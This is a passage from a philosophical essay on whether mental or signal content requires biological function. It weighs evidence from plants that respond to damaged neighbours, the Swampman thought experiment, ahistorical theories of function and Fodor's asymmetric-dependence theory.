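Even if Bergstrom and colleagues are right, they have shown only that something can be a *signal* without a function. On their definition, the leaked chemical is informative, which we already knew. A nonfunctionalist who adopts the definition still has to explain why the chemical is false, and not just misleading, when there are no herbivores.

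The evolutionary definition also has a gap, because evolved senders and receivers may not be enough for a signal. In *Signals Are Minimal Causes*, Artiga gives the example of wind-borne pollen. Plants have evolved to release it at the right time of year, and other plants have evolved to respond to it, but pollination isn't communication. Artiga explains that a signal only triggers a response, whereas pollen supplies part of what the response needs. The chemical in our example is more like a signal in this respect, even in the first generation, because it triggers defenses that the neighbor builds from its own resources. Artiga still wouldn't count it as a signal at that point, because he adds his condition to the evolutionary definition, which requires both sides to have evolved functions.

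## Do plants that respond to damaged neighbours show content without function?

The two plants in the numerical example were assumed to share no history. Real plants have long histories, and whether they support Bauer's suggestion depends on what selection favored. Biologists know a good deal about how one plant responds to another's damage, but less about why the damaged plant releases the chemicals.

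### From a bitten leaf to a defended neighbor

When an insect bites a leaf, it breaks open the leaf's cells. Within seconds, enzymes already in the leaf turn fatty molecules into lighter ones called green-leaf volatiles, which give freshly mown grass its smell. The plant also switches on genes and starts making other volatiles, such as terpenoids. According to Heil and Karban, in *Explaining evolution of plant communication by airborne signals*, damaged plants release both kinds.

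The chemicals then drift to other leaves, usually over short distances. Biologists generally don't know how plants detect them. *Where, When, and Why Do Plant Volatiles Mediate Ecological Signaling?* (Schuman, 2023) describes ethylene, a gaseous plant hormone, as an exception because biologists have identified the proteins that bind it.

A neighbor that detects the chemicals may switch on its defenses immediately, for example by making proteins that interfere with insects' digestion. Or the chemicals may only prime it. A primed plant is no more resistant than before, but it defends itself faster and more strongly if attacked. Lima beans defend themselves by secreting nectar that attracts ants and other predators of plant-eating insects. Heil and Karban report that shoots secreted more nectar after a standard injury if they had previously been exposed to airborne chemicals from damaged neighbors.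 Priming uses few resources, so the plant wastes little if no attack comes.

The first reports of such effects, in 1983, concerned willows, poplars and sugar maples. Critics found other possible explanations for the results, and for years most ecologists considered "talking trees" discredited, until better-controlled experiments changed their view. Schuman cites studies of more than 30 species, which found priming or induced defenses more often than not, with no strong sign of publication bias. Most of this work was done in laboratories and greenhouses, though, so the field experiments deserve more attention.

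### What happened in the field

Wild tobacco often grows beside sagebrush, a shrub of western North America. Karban and his colleagues clipped sagebrush to imitate insect damage and found that insects ate less of the leaves of tobacco beside clipped bushes than of tobacco beside unclipped ones. The effect disappeared when the plants were more than about 10 to 15 cm apart. Over five years of experiments, tobacco with clipped neighbors produced at least as many flowers and seeds as tobacco with unclipped neighbors.

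*Herbivore damage to sagebrush induces resistance in wild tobacco* (2003) reports two complications. Clipping a neighboring tobacco plant instead of a sagebrush had no effect on leaf damage. Tobacco close to sagebrush also produced fewer seed capsules than tobacco far away, so the protection apparently didn't make up for the other disadvantages of growing there.

Sagebrush also responds to damaged sagebrush up to 60 cm away, which is within the normal spacing of wild bushes. *Communication among sagebrush benefits receiver plants* (Karban, Shiojiri and Ishizaki, 2012) reports small benefits for plants with clipped neighbours. Seedlings were more likely to survive their first dry season. Young established plants were no more or less likely to survive, but they grew more branches and flower clusters over 12 years.

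An experiment on three annual species found no benefit to the neighbors of damaged plants. In *Complex Consequences of Herbivory and Interplant Cues in Three Annual Plants*, Pearse, Porensky and colleagues (2012) set up 180 plots in a Californian grassland, with neighbors 7.5 cm apart. They crushed or pricked the leaves of some plants and counted the seeds their neighbors produced over their lifetimes. When the two plants had the same mother, having a wounded neighbor reduced seed production by 30 percent, though the result was only marginally significant (P = 0.08). When they were unrelated, it made no significant difference.

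The roots of these plants probably overlapped, so the effect on seeds may not have come through the air. But Pearse and colleagues placed potted plants next to the wounded ones for two days, then fed the potted plants to caterpillars indoors. In one species, a wild mustard, a caterpillar that eats many kinds of plant ate 141 percent more leaf if the mustard had been near a wounded neighbor. A caterpillar that specializes in the mustard family ate less, but only if the neighbor was a relative. A chemical that prepares a plant for one insect may therefore make it more vulnerable to another.

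Responding to a damaged neighbor seems to benefit sagebrush and, on balance, tobacco growing beside a clipped bush, but it isn't safe to assume that it benefits plants generally. A biologist who says that the response evolved in a species because it protects the plant needs evidence of a benefit in that species.

### Were the clippers a false alarm?

Heil and Karban say that clipping the sagebrush, which no insect had touched, gave the tobacco "misinformation about a high risk of herbivory." They find it surprising at first that the tobacco benefited. They explain that the chemicals probably only primed the tobacco, so it didn't mount its full defenses until insects later attacked.

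This case is similar to that of the experimenter who opens a bottle of chemicals. Whether the signal was true depends on which content we assign to it. It was false if it meant that insects were eating the sagebrush, but true if it meant that something had torn leaves nearby. If it meant that insects would soon attack the tobacco, it may have been true by luck, since the clipping was no evidence of a coming attack.

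Papineau's recipe supports the last of these, provided that the tobacco's response has the function of protecting it from insects. Torn leaves next door matter to the tobacco only because they usually mean insects are on their way. A nonfunctionalist who assigns content by payoffs would reach the same answer, whereas Neander's theory would support something closer to the torn leaves. The experiments can't show which way of assigning content is right, because they measure what the response does and not what makes it correct.

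### Why release the chemicals at all?

Biologists have proposed several explanations, which can all be true together. One volatile may be a leak while another in the same blend has a function.

The simplest explanation is that the chemicals are a by-product of damage. If so, tearing a leaf should release them whether or not anything benefits. Green-leaf volatiles fit this prediction well, since the leaf already contains what it needs to make them. Compounds the plant starts making only after an attack fit it less well, and *Unclear Intentions* (2019), a review of eavesdropping in plants and microbes, says some of these are probably signals. Ninkovic, Markovic and Rensing (2020), in *Plant volatiles as cues and signals in plant communication*, go further and treat a volatile as a signal when stress changes the blend a plant gives off. But making a chemical in response to an attack suggests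 at most that the chemical does something useful, which need not be informing neighbours.

The chemicals may instead defend the damaged plant directly. If so, a plant that releases them should do better than one that doesn't, even without predators or neighbors. Heil and Karban cite experiments in which volatiles repelled insects or harmed microbes, so direct defense is plausible for many compounds. But some insects and parasitic plants use volatiles to find their hosts, so it is hard to say whether the damaged plant gains overall.

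A third possibility is that the chemicals attract the enemies of whatever is eating the plant. If so, releasing them should benefit the plant only when those enemies are around. *Herbivory-induced volatiles function as defenses increasing fitness of the native plant* (Schuman, Barthel and Baldwin, 2012) tested this on wild tobacco over two years, comparing plants that released the chemicals with plants genetically altered not to. The plants that released them produced twice as many buds and flowers, but only when predatory bugs halved the number of herbivores on them. This is the best evidence for any of the explanations, because it measures the emitter's reproduction. But it comes from one species, and Schuman wrote in 2023 that it might still be the only demonstration that attracting enemies increases a plant's fitness.

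The chemicals could also carry information between parts of the same plant. Two branches may be close together in the air but poorly connected by the plant's vessels, so a volatile can reach the second branch sooner than a signal inside the plant. This explanation predicts that blocking the air between branches would leave the undamaged one less resistant, and that the ability to detect volatiles will be most developed in plants with complicated branching. The first prediction has good support, since volatiles from damaged parts induce resistance elsewhere on the same plant in sagebrush, lima beans, poplars and blueberries. Heil and Karban like this explanation because it accounts for detection as well as release. But they don't show that release evolved for this purpose, and the benefit to the plant's own branches could be accidental.

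Finally, plants might have evolved to release the chemicals because doing so protects their relatives. If so, emitters should gain through the extra offspring those relatives produce. Most of the evidence, however, is about whether plants respond more strongly to relatives. *Kin recognition affects plant communication and defence* reports that sagebrush does. In one test, each bush had one branch next to a clipped close relative and another next to a clipped distant relative. The branch near the distant relative suffered more damage in 13 of 18 bushes in the first year and 14 of 17 in the second. If relatedness made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in ten for the first year and one in 80 for the second. Karban and colleagues call the effect small, and they could not detect it in a regression analysis of another field experiment.

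Even a large effect of this kind wouldn't show that release evolved to help kin, because responding more strongly to cues from kin can benefit the receiver. Yamauchi, Takabayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of sensitivity to warning cues from kin in plants*, describe two ways this could happen. Herbivores may prefer certain genotypes, so that an attack on a relative is a better warning than an attack on a stranger. Or herbivores may move on to the nearest plant, which is often a relative. There is some support for the first idea in tall goldenrod. Shiojiri, Ishizaki and Ando (2021), in *Plant–plant communication and community of herbivores on tall goldenrod*, found that different genotypes host different communities of insects and other arthropods, and that plants respond more strongly to genetically similar neighbors.

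### Could plants evolve to warn one another?

Scott, Kiers and West (2025), in *The evolution of signaling and monitoring in plant–fungal networks*, built a mathematical model to find out. Plants live in patches of N. In some generations herbivores arrive, and they attack one plant in each patch before the others. That plant can invest an amount x in a warning, and its neighbors respond to the extent y. The plants lose the following amounts of fecundity, or potential offspring:

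- the plant attacked first: d + cx
- each neighbor: d(1 − xy) + sxy

Here d is the damage from an attack, c is what a plant loses by warning, and s is what a plant loses by defending itself, which is less than d. A neighbor that responds fully gains (d − s)x from the warning, but selection drives x to zero however large that gain is.

The reason is that each patch has room for only N plants in the next generation. Suppose a patch has three plants, each able to produce 100 seedlings, and that an attack reduces this number by 40, defense by 5 and a full warning by 1. Without a warning, every plant produces 60 seedlings, and the first plant attacked can expect to fill one of the three places. If it warns its neighbors, it produces 59 seedlings and they produce 95 each. It can then expect to fill only about 0.71 places (3 × 59/249), and its neighbors gain exactly what it loses.

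Kinship doesn't solve the problem. The neighbors' offspring replace the plant's own offspring, and can't be more closely related to the plant than those are. Even among identical clones, the gain from warning would only equal the loss. Scott and colleagues also find that warning doesn't evolve if the young plants disperse before competing for places.

Animals can escape this trap more easily, because they can help relatives and then move away to compete with strangers. Some may also protect themselves by calling, whereas a plant gives its warning when it is already under attack. In the model, plant warnings can still evolve if plants can direct them specifically at relatives, or if the plants they help aren't the ones they compete with. Scott and colleagues also suggest testing whether a plant benefits when its neighbors' defenses reduce the local herbivore population.

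False warnings do better than honest ones at first, because they make competitors waste resources on defense. But neighbors then evolve to ignore the warnings. Selection can favor hiding an attack if the neighbors' net gain from defense, d − s, exceeds the fitness lost by hiding it. Plants that go on releasing the chemicals may therefore be unable to stop without losing too much fitness. They may also gain something from the release that the model leaves out, as the tobacco did from predatory bugs.

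The same points apply whether the chemicals travel through the air or underground. Mycorrhizal fungi, which trade soil nutrients for carbon from plants, can connect the roots of several plants. In laboratory experiments, when caterpillars infest a tomato plant, other tomato plants on the same fungal network produce more defensive enzymes. *Inter-plant communication through mycorrhizal networks mediates complex adaptive behaviour in plant communities* (Gorzelak, Asay and colleagues, 2015) describes "tree talk" as a foundational process in forests.

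Other ecologists think such claims have gone too far. In a 2023 critique, Karst, Jones and Hoeksema blame "positive citation bias and overinterpreted results" for misinformation about fungal networks in forests. The tomato experiments show that something passes between connected plants in a laboratory, but not that the same happens between trees in a forest, let alone that the attacked plant's role evolved to warn others.

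Scott and colleagues propose that the fungus may give the warning. It depends on its plants for carbon, so it gains if they stay healthy, and in the model it can evolve to detect an attack on one plant and warn the rest. Selection never favors false warnings from the fungus, because they would weaken the plants it trades with. If this is how tomatoes learn of an attack, the case does not count against teleosemantics, because the fungus and the plants would both have evolved for the exchange. They would meet even Millikan's requirement of cooperation. Experiments have not yet shown whether the fungus sends a warning or the tomatoes respond to a simple cue.

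### The emitter's function and the receiver's

A nonfunctionalist can be fairly confident that, in most species, releasing the chemicals doesn't have the function of informing neighboring plants. Heil and Karban knew of no study showing that the damaged plant gains from its neighbors' resistance, and Scott and colleagues still find little evidence of honest signaling between plants of the same species.

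The chemicals may still have a semantic function. If sagebrush releases them to prepare its other branches for damage, the sender and receiver are parts of one plant and have the same interests. The chemicals would be a signal by all the usual definitions, and the neighbour would be overhearing it, much as a jumping spider makes use of a wolf spider's courtship. Any content would come from a function that doesn't involve the neighbour. Green-leaf volatiles that simply leak from a torn leaf are a better example for a nonfunctionalist.

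In the ordinary case, the receiving plant would have evolved to respond to a cue from its damaged neighbor. This requires that damage to a neighbor predicted attack fairly well, that plants reproduced more because they responded, and that this advantage helped the response spread or persist. Present benefits, such as those in sagebrush, are only indirect evidence of such a history.

Better evidence comes from a study of tall goldenrod by Kalske and colleagues, which Schuman describes. Plants from populations without herbivore pressure responded mainly to neighbors of their own genotype. Herbivory appears to select for communication among different genotypes. This fits the hypothesis that goldenrods first evolved to detect their own damaged parts, and that insect attacks then favored plants that also responded to neighbors of other genotypes. If that is right, responding to those neighbors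 is a function, at least in the populations that insects attack.

For a case to be nonfunctional on both sides, the release must not have evolved to inform anything, the neighbor's response must also be an accident, and nothing else in either plant may have a function that explains the content. Tobacco growing beside sagebrush comes close to meeting these conditions. Sagebrush gives off large amounts of methyl jasmonate, a volatile form of a hormone that plants use to switch on defenses after damage. Tobacco may respond to sagebrush only because the chemical acts on this internal defense system, which would help explain why tobacco does not respond to clipped tobacco.

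Tomatoes are perhaps an even better example. They make defensive proteins when exposed to gases from sagebrush, but their wild ancestors lived in South America, far from any sagebrush. Selection can hardly have favored them for responding to it.

Even so, the tomato's hormone system has the function of switching on defenses when something damages the tomato. A teleosemanticist can say that the hormone's activity inside the tomato means that the tomato is under attack, and that this is false when sagebrush triggers the activity. In this respect, the tomato resembles the monkeys that run from any loud noise.

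To remove that function as well, we could look for protection that doesn't involve the plant's own defenses. *Volatile-Mediated Induced and Passively Acquired Resistance in Sagebrush (Artemisia tridentata)* (Grof-Tisza, Kruizenga and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes resistance that a plant produces from resistance that it acquires passively. If a neighbor's chemicals settle on a leaf and repel insects, the leaf benefits without needing an evolved response. But the leaf doesn't interpret the chemicals, just as a person's skin doesn't interpret insect repellent, so there is little reason to say that they have content for it.

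Plants are therefore a fairly good case against the claim that all content is functional, for anyone who already accepts that leaked chemicals have content. Millikan doesn't accept this, and the biology gives her no reason to. Plants are a poor case against the claim that content depends on function somewhere in the system, because no well-studied example has a receiver that appears to read the chemicals but lacks a relevant function.

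The most useful measurement would separate a plant's response to its neighbors from its response to its own damaged branches. Biologists could measure both responses, along with lifetime seed production, in populations with and without a long history of herbivores. If only the response to neighbors is weaker where herbivores have been absent, selection has probably maintained it elsewhere because responding to neighbors is itself beneficial, and the chemicals are a cue that plants evolved to use. If the two responses always vary together, the response to neighbors may be a by-product, but of a system that evolved to detect damage, so a teleosemanticist could still explain its content by that function. For a clear counterexample, biologists would have to trace the response to a mechanism that selection had never favored for dealing with damage or danger of any kind.

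## Could a state have content without any history of selection?

All known plants that respond to a damaged neighbor do so through machinery shaped at least partly by selection, so philosophers have instead imagined a person with no history of selection. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning destroys his body as he walks through a swamp, and that other matter in the swamp forms a molecule-for-molecule copy of him by chance. The copy, known as Swampman, greets Davidson's friends and writes philosophy papers, and nobody could tell from his behavior that he isn't Davidson.

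Swampman is a cleaner test than the first monkey's bark, because he has all of a person's abilities and differs only in his past. He has no ancestors and has never learned anything. The objection to teleosemantics runs as follows:

1. On a selected-effect theory, a state has content only if selection or learning has given a function to the state or to the systems that produce and use it.
2. Neither selection nor learning has acted on anything in Swampman.
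3. So none of his states has content, and he has no beliefs, desires or intentions.
4. But he obviously has some.
5. So the theory is false.

Step 4 doesn't require Swampman to have all of Davidson's thoughts. In *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, Papineau (2022) imagines a swamp copy of himself and allows that it might be unable to think about his wife, whom it has never met. But he finds it odd to deny that the copy can represent the wetness of the water around it or the attractions of the dry bank.

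What Hundertmark calls standard teleosemantics combines two claims, that content depends on function and that function depends on history. Even if every step of the Swampman argument is right, it counts only against the combination, so we could keep the first claim and give up the second. Many people who feel sure that Swampman sees the bank also feel sure that his heart is for pumping blood. If we trust both reactions, the case suggests that functions don't need a history, but it isn't evidence that there can be content without function.

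### Denying that Swampman thinks

Millikan and Neander accept step 3 and reject step 4. They can still explain Swampman's behavior. When he climbs onto the bank, a state of his brain causes him to do so, and Davidson's brain would have been in the same physical state. But on their view, seeing that the bank is dry isn't why he climbs onto it, since he doesn't see that anything is the case.

The reply is harder to accept for philosophers who explain consciousness in terms of content. Fred Dretske and Michael Tye hold that to have a conscious experience is to be in a state with a certain kind of content. *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism* (Peters 2014) reports that Dretske was willing to say that Swampman isn't conscious, and that Tye first said the opposite but later agreed. On their view, Swampman could burn his hand and scream without feeling pain. A teleosemanticist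 with a different theory of consciousness can avoid this conclusion, though Swampman would still be unable to think that his hand hurts.

### Treating Swampman as mere fiction

Another reply grants that Swampman seems to have thoughts but denies that this matters. We recognize water by its appearance and behavior, but chemists discovered that it is H₂O, and imagining a planet whose rivers contain some other clear, tasteless liquid doesn't refute them. Papineau thinks that we likewise recognize representation by signs such as behavior that suits the circumstances, and that a history of selection underlies those signs in the actual world. On his view, Swampman shows the signs without the history, so he is a fake representer, just as the imaginary liquid would be fake water.

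Peter Schulte objects to this comparison because two things can always go together without one being the nature of the other. Water is the liquid that covers 71 percent of the Earth, but that isn't what makes it water. Being H₂O is a better candidate for water's nature because it explains how water behaves. What a brain state does now is explained by its physical makeup, which Swampman shares with Davidson, and a history of selection doesn't seem to explain it.

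Papineau answers that the nature of a kind must explain why its typical features keep occurring together. Swallows, insect-eating bats and dragonflies all have sharp senses, large beaks or mouths and the ability to swoop, because selection shaped them all to catch insects in the air. He thinks representational systems are similar. They typically recognize the same thing from varied stimuli, as a monkey recognizes a leopard from different angles. They also build complex representations from simpler ones, such as those of edges and distances, and adjust their responses through learning. Selection for fitting behavior to circumstances explains these similarities. Common ancestry doesn't, because eyes alone have evolved independently dozens of times.

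This explains well why the features cluster, but it is less convincing as an account of what each individual must have. Papineau says that nothing can be an aerial insectivore unless selection has shaped it to be one. But if lightning assembled a swallow that caught flies in flight, it would be strange to deny that it was an aerial insectivore. If it is one despite having no history of selection, it is hard to see why Swampman's states couldn't have content.

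Papineau also makes a concession that helps nonfunctionalists. Schulte suggested that teleosemanticists could say our ordinary idea of representation includes a standard that true judgments meet and false ones don't, and that selection explains this standard. Papineau replies that theories that don't appeal to history also assign truth conditions, and so already distinguish true from false. One of his examples is success semantics, which doesn't rely on biological functions. If he is right, this counts against the argument that only functions can explain error, whatever we think about Swampman.

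### Letting him learn

If learning can give functions to parts of the brain, as Garson and Papineau both think, Swampman need not lack content for long. As he moves around, the connections in his brain that lead to success would outlast others, and the states involved would acquire functions and therefore content.

This makes the result less shocking, but the objection applies to Swampman's first minute as much as to his first year. Learning may also fail to supply the most basic contents. Peters argues that a person can learn that the red, round thing in front of them is a tomato, but doesn't learn to see it as red and round. If that is right, Swampman might soon have thoughts about tomatoes while his perceptions of color and shape still had no content, which seems backwards.

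### The first creature that represented anything

Dismissing Swampman as imaginary works only if there are no real creatures like him. Papineau accepts this, and says that if there were many creatures that seemed to represent things but had no history of selection, such a history couldn't be what all representers have in common. Peters argues that there have been many creatures relevantly similar to Swampman.

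We have states with content, and we descend from creatures that had none, so some creature must have been the first to have such a state. Peters calls her C1. A random mutation gives her an inner state, R, which occurs when something of kind X is nearby and makes her behave in a way that helps her survive. Her offspring inherit R and behave just as she does. On a selected-effect theory, R comes to have a function, and therefore content, in her descendants but not in C1 herself.

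C1 is in the same position as the first striped zebra, whose stripes helped her without yet having a function. Peters adds that every type of representation must have had a first owner, so teleosemanticists can't dismiss C1 as an odd exception. Gradual evolution doesn't help them either, because R may differ only slightly from the state that preceded it.

This undermines the simple reply that only imaginary creatures cause trouble, but C1 lacks what makes Swampman convincing. We are inclined to say that Swampman sees the bank because he does everything a person does. The first creature with a state like R may have been something like a worm that flinched from shadows, and few people have a firm opinion about whether the flinch involved a representation. A later case, such as the first monkey to recognize a new kind of predator, is more persuasive. But that monkey's new state guides nerves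 and muscles that selection had long been shaping, so under Papineau's recipe it could get content through the functions of the systems that use it. A real counterpart to Swampman would need rich abilities with no relevant history, and evolution doesn't produce creatures like that.

Peters also considers teleosemanticists who deny that R has content in C1. One worry, from Graham Macdonald, is that selection then can't have favored R *for* representing X. A teleosemanticist can answer, as with the earliest alarm calls, that selection favored R because it produced the right behavior when X was near.

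Peters's main complaint is about consciousness. If a state needs content to be conscious, and needs a history of selection to have content, then the first creature with a state like our pain felt nothing, even though she behaved just like her offspring, who did feel pain. Consciousness would then seem to have no effect on behavior, and it would be unclear why consciousness evolved. This is a serious problem for views like Dretske's, but not for teleosemanticists who explain consciousness in some other way.

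In a footnote, Peters says that the same reasoning applies to historical theories of function. We can replace R with any useful new trait and ask why the trait should lack a function in its first owner that it has in her offspring. Someone persuaded by this would say that R has a function in C1 from the start. Peters's argument therefore supports nonfunctional content only if we continue to define functions by their history, and otherwise supports a different theory of function.

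### Functions without a past

Bence Nanay has proposed such a theory, partly because he thinks historical theories are circular. On a historical theory, the function of a heart depends on what earlier hearts did, so we first have to know which things are hearts. If we define hearts as the things whose function is to pump blood, we have explained function in terms of function.

Nanay (2014), in *Teleosemantics without Etiology*, therefore looks at what a particular trait *would* do. Roughly, a trait has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's inclusive fitness. He makes this more exact by comparing possible worlds, or ways things could have gone. There must be a fairly close possible world, other than the actual one, in which the trait does the thing and this increases fitness. That world must be closer to ours than any in which the trait does the thing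 without increasing fitness. A stopped heart still has the function of pumping because pumping would increase fitness. Killing predators by wiggling one's ears would also increase fitness, but it isn't a function of ears because no world in which it happens is close enough.

On this theory, Swampman's heart has the function of pumping. Nanay applies the theory to content only for what he calls pragmatic representations, which guide actions directly. To pick up a cup, for example, a person has to represent its location, size and weight. A pragmatic representation represents such a property if carrying information about it would contribute to the organism's fitness. Swampman could therefore misjudge the weight of a cup. Nanay excludes beliefs from his theory, so it leaves open whether Swampman has any.

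One difficulty is that correct representations can be fatal. If someone throws a hand grenade at Nanay and he catches it, he has represented its position correctly and will die as a result. Nanay answers that in a nearby possible world, where he had more sensible beliefs and desires, the same information would have helped him duck.

In *New norms for teleosemantics* (2004), Timothy Schroeder argues that teleosemanticists should base the functions of neural structures on regulation, or "cybernetic governance," rather than on natural selection. Our bodies regulate their own temperature, for instance. As Hundertmark explains the theory, a regulating system carries information about whether it has reached a goal state and feeds that information back into itself to reduce the remaining difference. A part's function is to do whatever the system regulates it to do. A state in a toad's brain represents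 prey if the toad's nervous system regulates it to occur when prey is present. Swampman's body would regulate itself just as Davidson's did, so his states would have content from the beginning.

Mark Bauer, who argues for content without function in plants, has also defended an ahistorical teleosemantics. He bases it on how scientists explain mechanisms, which he claims lets a part have a function whether or not it performs that function. He thinks his theory has the advantage of assuming less than its rivals, since it needs neither natural selection nor Nanay's facts about what would increase fitness. According to Hundertmark, a state has a certain content on Bauer's theory if one system is disposed to produce the state when that content holds, and another is disposed to respond adaptively. Bauer's two projects are compatible, because he can hold that some content comes from ahistorical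 functions and other content doesn't need a function.

But theories like these make nonfunctional content harder to find, because if functions are more widespread, fewer helpful effects are accidents. On Nanay's theory, for example, R already has a function, because it helps C1 from the first generation and would go on helping her in similar circumstances.

### Too much of the present, or the past again

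Hundertmark argues that all three theories face a dilemma. Each requires the systems that produce or use a representation to be disposed to do certain things, and whether they would do those things depends on the rest of the body and on the surroundings.

Suppose we judge what a system would do by its actual body and surroundings. On Schroeder's theory, a person's visual states have content only if the visual system is disposed to correct them when they don't match the world. In a pitch-dark room it wouldn't correct them, so they would lose their content. But people can have visual hallucinations in the dark, and a hallucination represents something even if nothing is there. Nanay's theory has a similar problem. An animal in a protected enclosure, where people control its breeding, might be unable to do anything that affects its fitness. On his theory, it would then have no pragmatic representations.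 Since Nanay thinks these distinguish actions from mere movements, the animal couldn't act at all.

Tye once suggested about Swampman that if a creature has no design, its states represent whatever they track while the creature is doing well. Peters raises a similar problem for this proposal. Suppose C1 runs away from a harmless, slithery animal. Running wastes her energy, so on Tye's proposal her inner state isn't about that animal. If those animals later catch a disease that would kill her, running begins to help, and her state comes to be about them although nothing in her has changed.

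We could instead ask what the systems would do in standard conditions. A sugar cube wrapped in plastic film is still soluble, and darkness might hide a disposition of the visual system in the same way. But standard conditions for vision must include connected eyes, working muscles and enough light. Hundertmark thinks the most plausible way to specify such conditions is that everything is working as designed. In an organism, he argues, "designed" refers to past selection, so the account again depends on history and Swampman's states have no content.

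The part of the dilemma about present circumstances is the stronger one. Sugar has standard conditions for dissolving, and nobody thinks that selection fixed them, so standard conditions don't always need a history. Hundertmark acknowledges that an ahistorical theorist might explain them another way, but it wouldn't be easy. Suppose Swampman had formed with severed optic nerves. A history of selection would explain why an ordinary person's optic nerves ought to be connected, but Swampman has only his present arrangement, in which they aren't. We could compare him with typical human beings, but it is unclear what makes him a member of their kind, and a theory that relies on kinds gives up the advantage Nanay claimed for looking only at particular traits.

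Nanay might reply that the nerves are intact in some nearby possible world. He already allows nearby worlds to differ in people's beliefs and desires, as in the grenade case. But the more changes he allows, the more functions people will have. Garson, in *There Are No Ahistorical Theories of Function*, imagines a geneticist who counts a world as nearby if her genome there differs by a single mutation. In some of those worlds she is resistant to malaria or dissolves plaque in her arteries much better than she does now. Her actual body would then be malfunctioning in countless ways. Nanay says that which worlds are close enough depends on what we want to explain. Garson doesn't think this solves the problem. Hundertmark also mentions the worry that wanting to explain something is itself a state with content, so it can't help explain what content is.

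### History hidden in the theory

Garson agrees that Nanay's theory is ahistorical, but argues that the main theories considered ahistorical are not. He thinks a theory of function must distinguish functions from accidents and allow for malfunction, and that these theories rely on history to do so.

Christopher Boorse says that a part's physiological function is what it typically contributes to survival and reproduction in its species. A disease that struck nearly everyone would then count as normal, as it did on the causal-role account. To avoid this, Boorse judges what is typical over a period stretching well into the past, perhaps over millennia. Garson thinks defenders of causal-role functions must give the same answer.

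John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter say that a trait's function is what it is disposed to contribute in the creature's natural habitat. If the surroundings change suddenly, they say, the old habitat still counts as the natural one for a while. If the Arctic ice melts, for example, the polar bear's thick fur will still be for life on the ice. Garson suspects that "natural habitat" just means the environment in which the species recently did well. He grants that their theory can give functions to new mutations, such as one that makes a flour beetle resistant to a pesticide. But flour beetles have a natural habitat because they have a past, and Swampman has no past to give him one.

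In *Functions and History*, Conley (2025) thinks that Garson misreads two of his targets. Conley says that Boorse uses history to define what is *normal*, not what a function is, and that Robert Cummins never accepted that his theory needed to allow for malfunction. A follower of Cummins can say that when we call a heart defective, we add our own expectations to the facts about what it does.

This is a reasonable defense of ahistorical functions, but it may not help ahistorical teleosemantics, which explains error as failure to perform a function. If our expectations determine what counts as failure, a frog's signal would be wrong only because of what people expect of it. If what is historically normal determines it, Swampman, which has no history, again has no standard for error.

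In *Putting History Back into Mechanisms*, Garson claims that a double of you formed by chance would have a heart that pumps blood, but not a mechanism *for* pumping, because mechanisms have proper functions and those depend on history. This argument also affects Bauer's proposal, but Bauer could accept that mechanisms have proper functions and deny that those functions depend on history. So by itself, the argument assumes much of what Garson would need to prove against him.

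### What if Swampman had no functions either?

Hundertmark and Garson make it harder to replace historical functions with ahistorical ones. This seems to help standard teleosemantics, but it could also help a nonfunctionalist. If functions that can explain error require a history, Swampman has no such functions. Anyone still certain that he sees the bank should then conclude that content can exist without function. The case for nonfunctional content needs both the intuition about Swampman and a reason to reject ahistorical functions. If Nanay, Schroeder or Bauer is right, Swampman's content is functional, and he is a problem only for the historical theory of function.

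A variation on the case would test more directly whether content requires function. Hundertmark mentions total locked-in syndrome, in which a person is fully conscious and has an inner monologue but can't move even their eyes. Suppose lightning in a swamp produces an exact copy of a patient with this condition who is thinking, "I am lying in bed." The copy has no history, and in his present state none of his thoughts can lead him to do anything useful. But he seems to be thinking that he is in bed, which is false because he is in a swamp.

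On some theories, such as Cummins's, parts of the copy's brain would still have functions because they contribute to his capacity to reason. Papineau could repeat that imaginary cases don't tell us what representation is. The case may also be persuasive only because we picture the copy as conscious. If consciousness gives his thoughts their content, then content doesn't need function in creatures like him, but this wouldn't help someone who thinks that a plant's chemicals have content.

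## If function does not fix content, what could?

Someone who is sure that Swampman sees the bank, or that a leaked chemical can be false, still has to say what gives these states their content. If the answer isn't a function, it has to do two things that functions do fairly well.

One task for any alternative to function is to explain error. Joan's state must mean "cat" even when a fox causes it, and something other than the state's function must give it that meaning.

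The other is to limit which things have content. Tree rings correlate with a tree's age, a river's level with recent rain upstream, and a shadow's shape with the shape of whatever casts it. If a theory implies that a plant's chemicals have content, it may imply that all of these do too, and critics would call it too liberal. Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, allow that tree rings "represent" age, but only in the very weak sense that the two correlate.

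A nonfunctionalist could accept that tree rings have content, but only if a ring can be wrong. Some trees grow two rings in one year, when a drought stops their growth and rain restarts it. Foresters call the extra ring a "false ring," but they only mean that it isn't an annual ring. Someone who counts it as a year's growth gets the tree's age wrong. If the ring itself is never wrong, then "content" is just another name for natural information.

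### Do mistakes depend on correct uses?

Jerry Fodor, who named the disjunction problem, also proposed a solution that doesn't mention functions. He thought that mistakes depend on correct uses, but that correct uses don't depend on mistakes. Simplifying a little, a state means "cat" if:

1. Cats reliably cause the state.
2. Some other things, such as foxes, also cause it.
3. Foxes cause it only because cats do, and cats would still cause it if foxes didn't.

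Fodor called the third condition asymmetric dependence. Small foxes cause Joan's state because they look like cats in poor light. If her brain changed so that things that look like cats no longer caused the state, both cats and foxes would stop causing it. If she instead learned to check for a fox's pointed muzzle, foxes would stop causing the state, but cats would still cause it. So the connection with foxes depends on the connection with cats, but not the reverse. Joan's state therefore means "cat," and she is wrong about the fox.

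None of this depends on the past. Slater calls Fodor's dependencies synchronic, meaning they hold at a single time. If Swampman's brain has the same dispositions as Davidson's, he can think about cats from his first minute.

The result changes if we break the connection with cats in a different way. Suppose that Joan's brain stays the same but all cats lose their fur and grow feathers. Cats would no longer cause her state, but small foxes still would, because they would still look the way cats used to look. The connection with foxes would not depend on the connection with cats. Fodor needs a reason to consider changes in Joan's brain and ignore changes in cats. He can't say that we should consider only changes that stop the state from meaning "cat," because his theory is supposed to explain why it means that.

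Another difficulty is that cats and foxes both affect Joan through a cat-like look. If that look stopped causing the state, neither animal would cause it by sight. So perhaps the state means "something that looks like a cat," in which case Joan is right about the fox.

Fodor answered that cats can cause our thoughts in many ways. Joan might hear a meow or read a note from a neighbor, so cats would still cause her state even if their usual look didn't. This answer works fairly well for people but less well for simpler creatures. A frog detects flies only as small, dark, moving things, and Fodor accepted that its signal is about such things. On his view, as on Neander's, a frog that snaps at a speck of dirt hasn't misrepresented anything.

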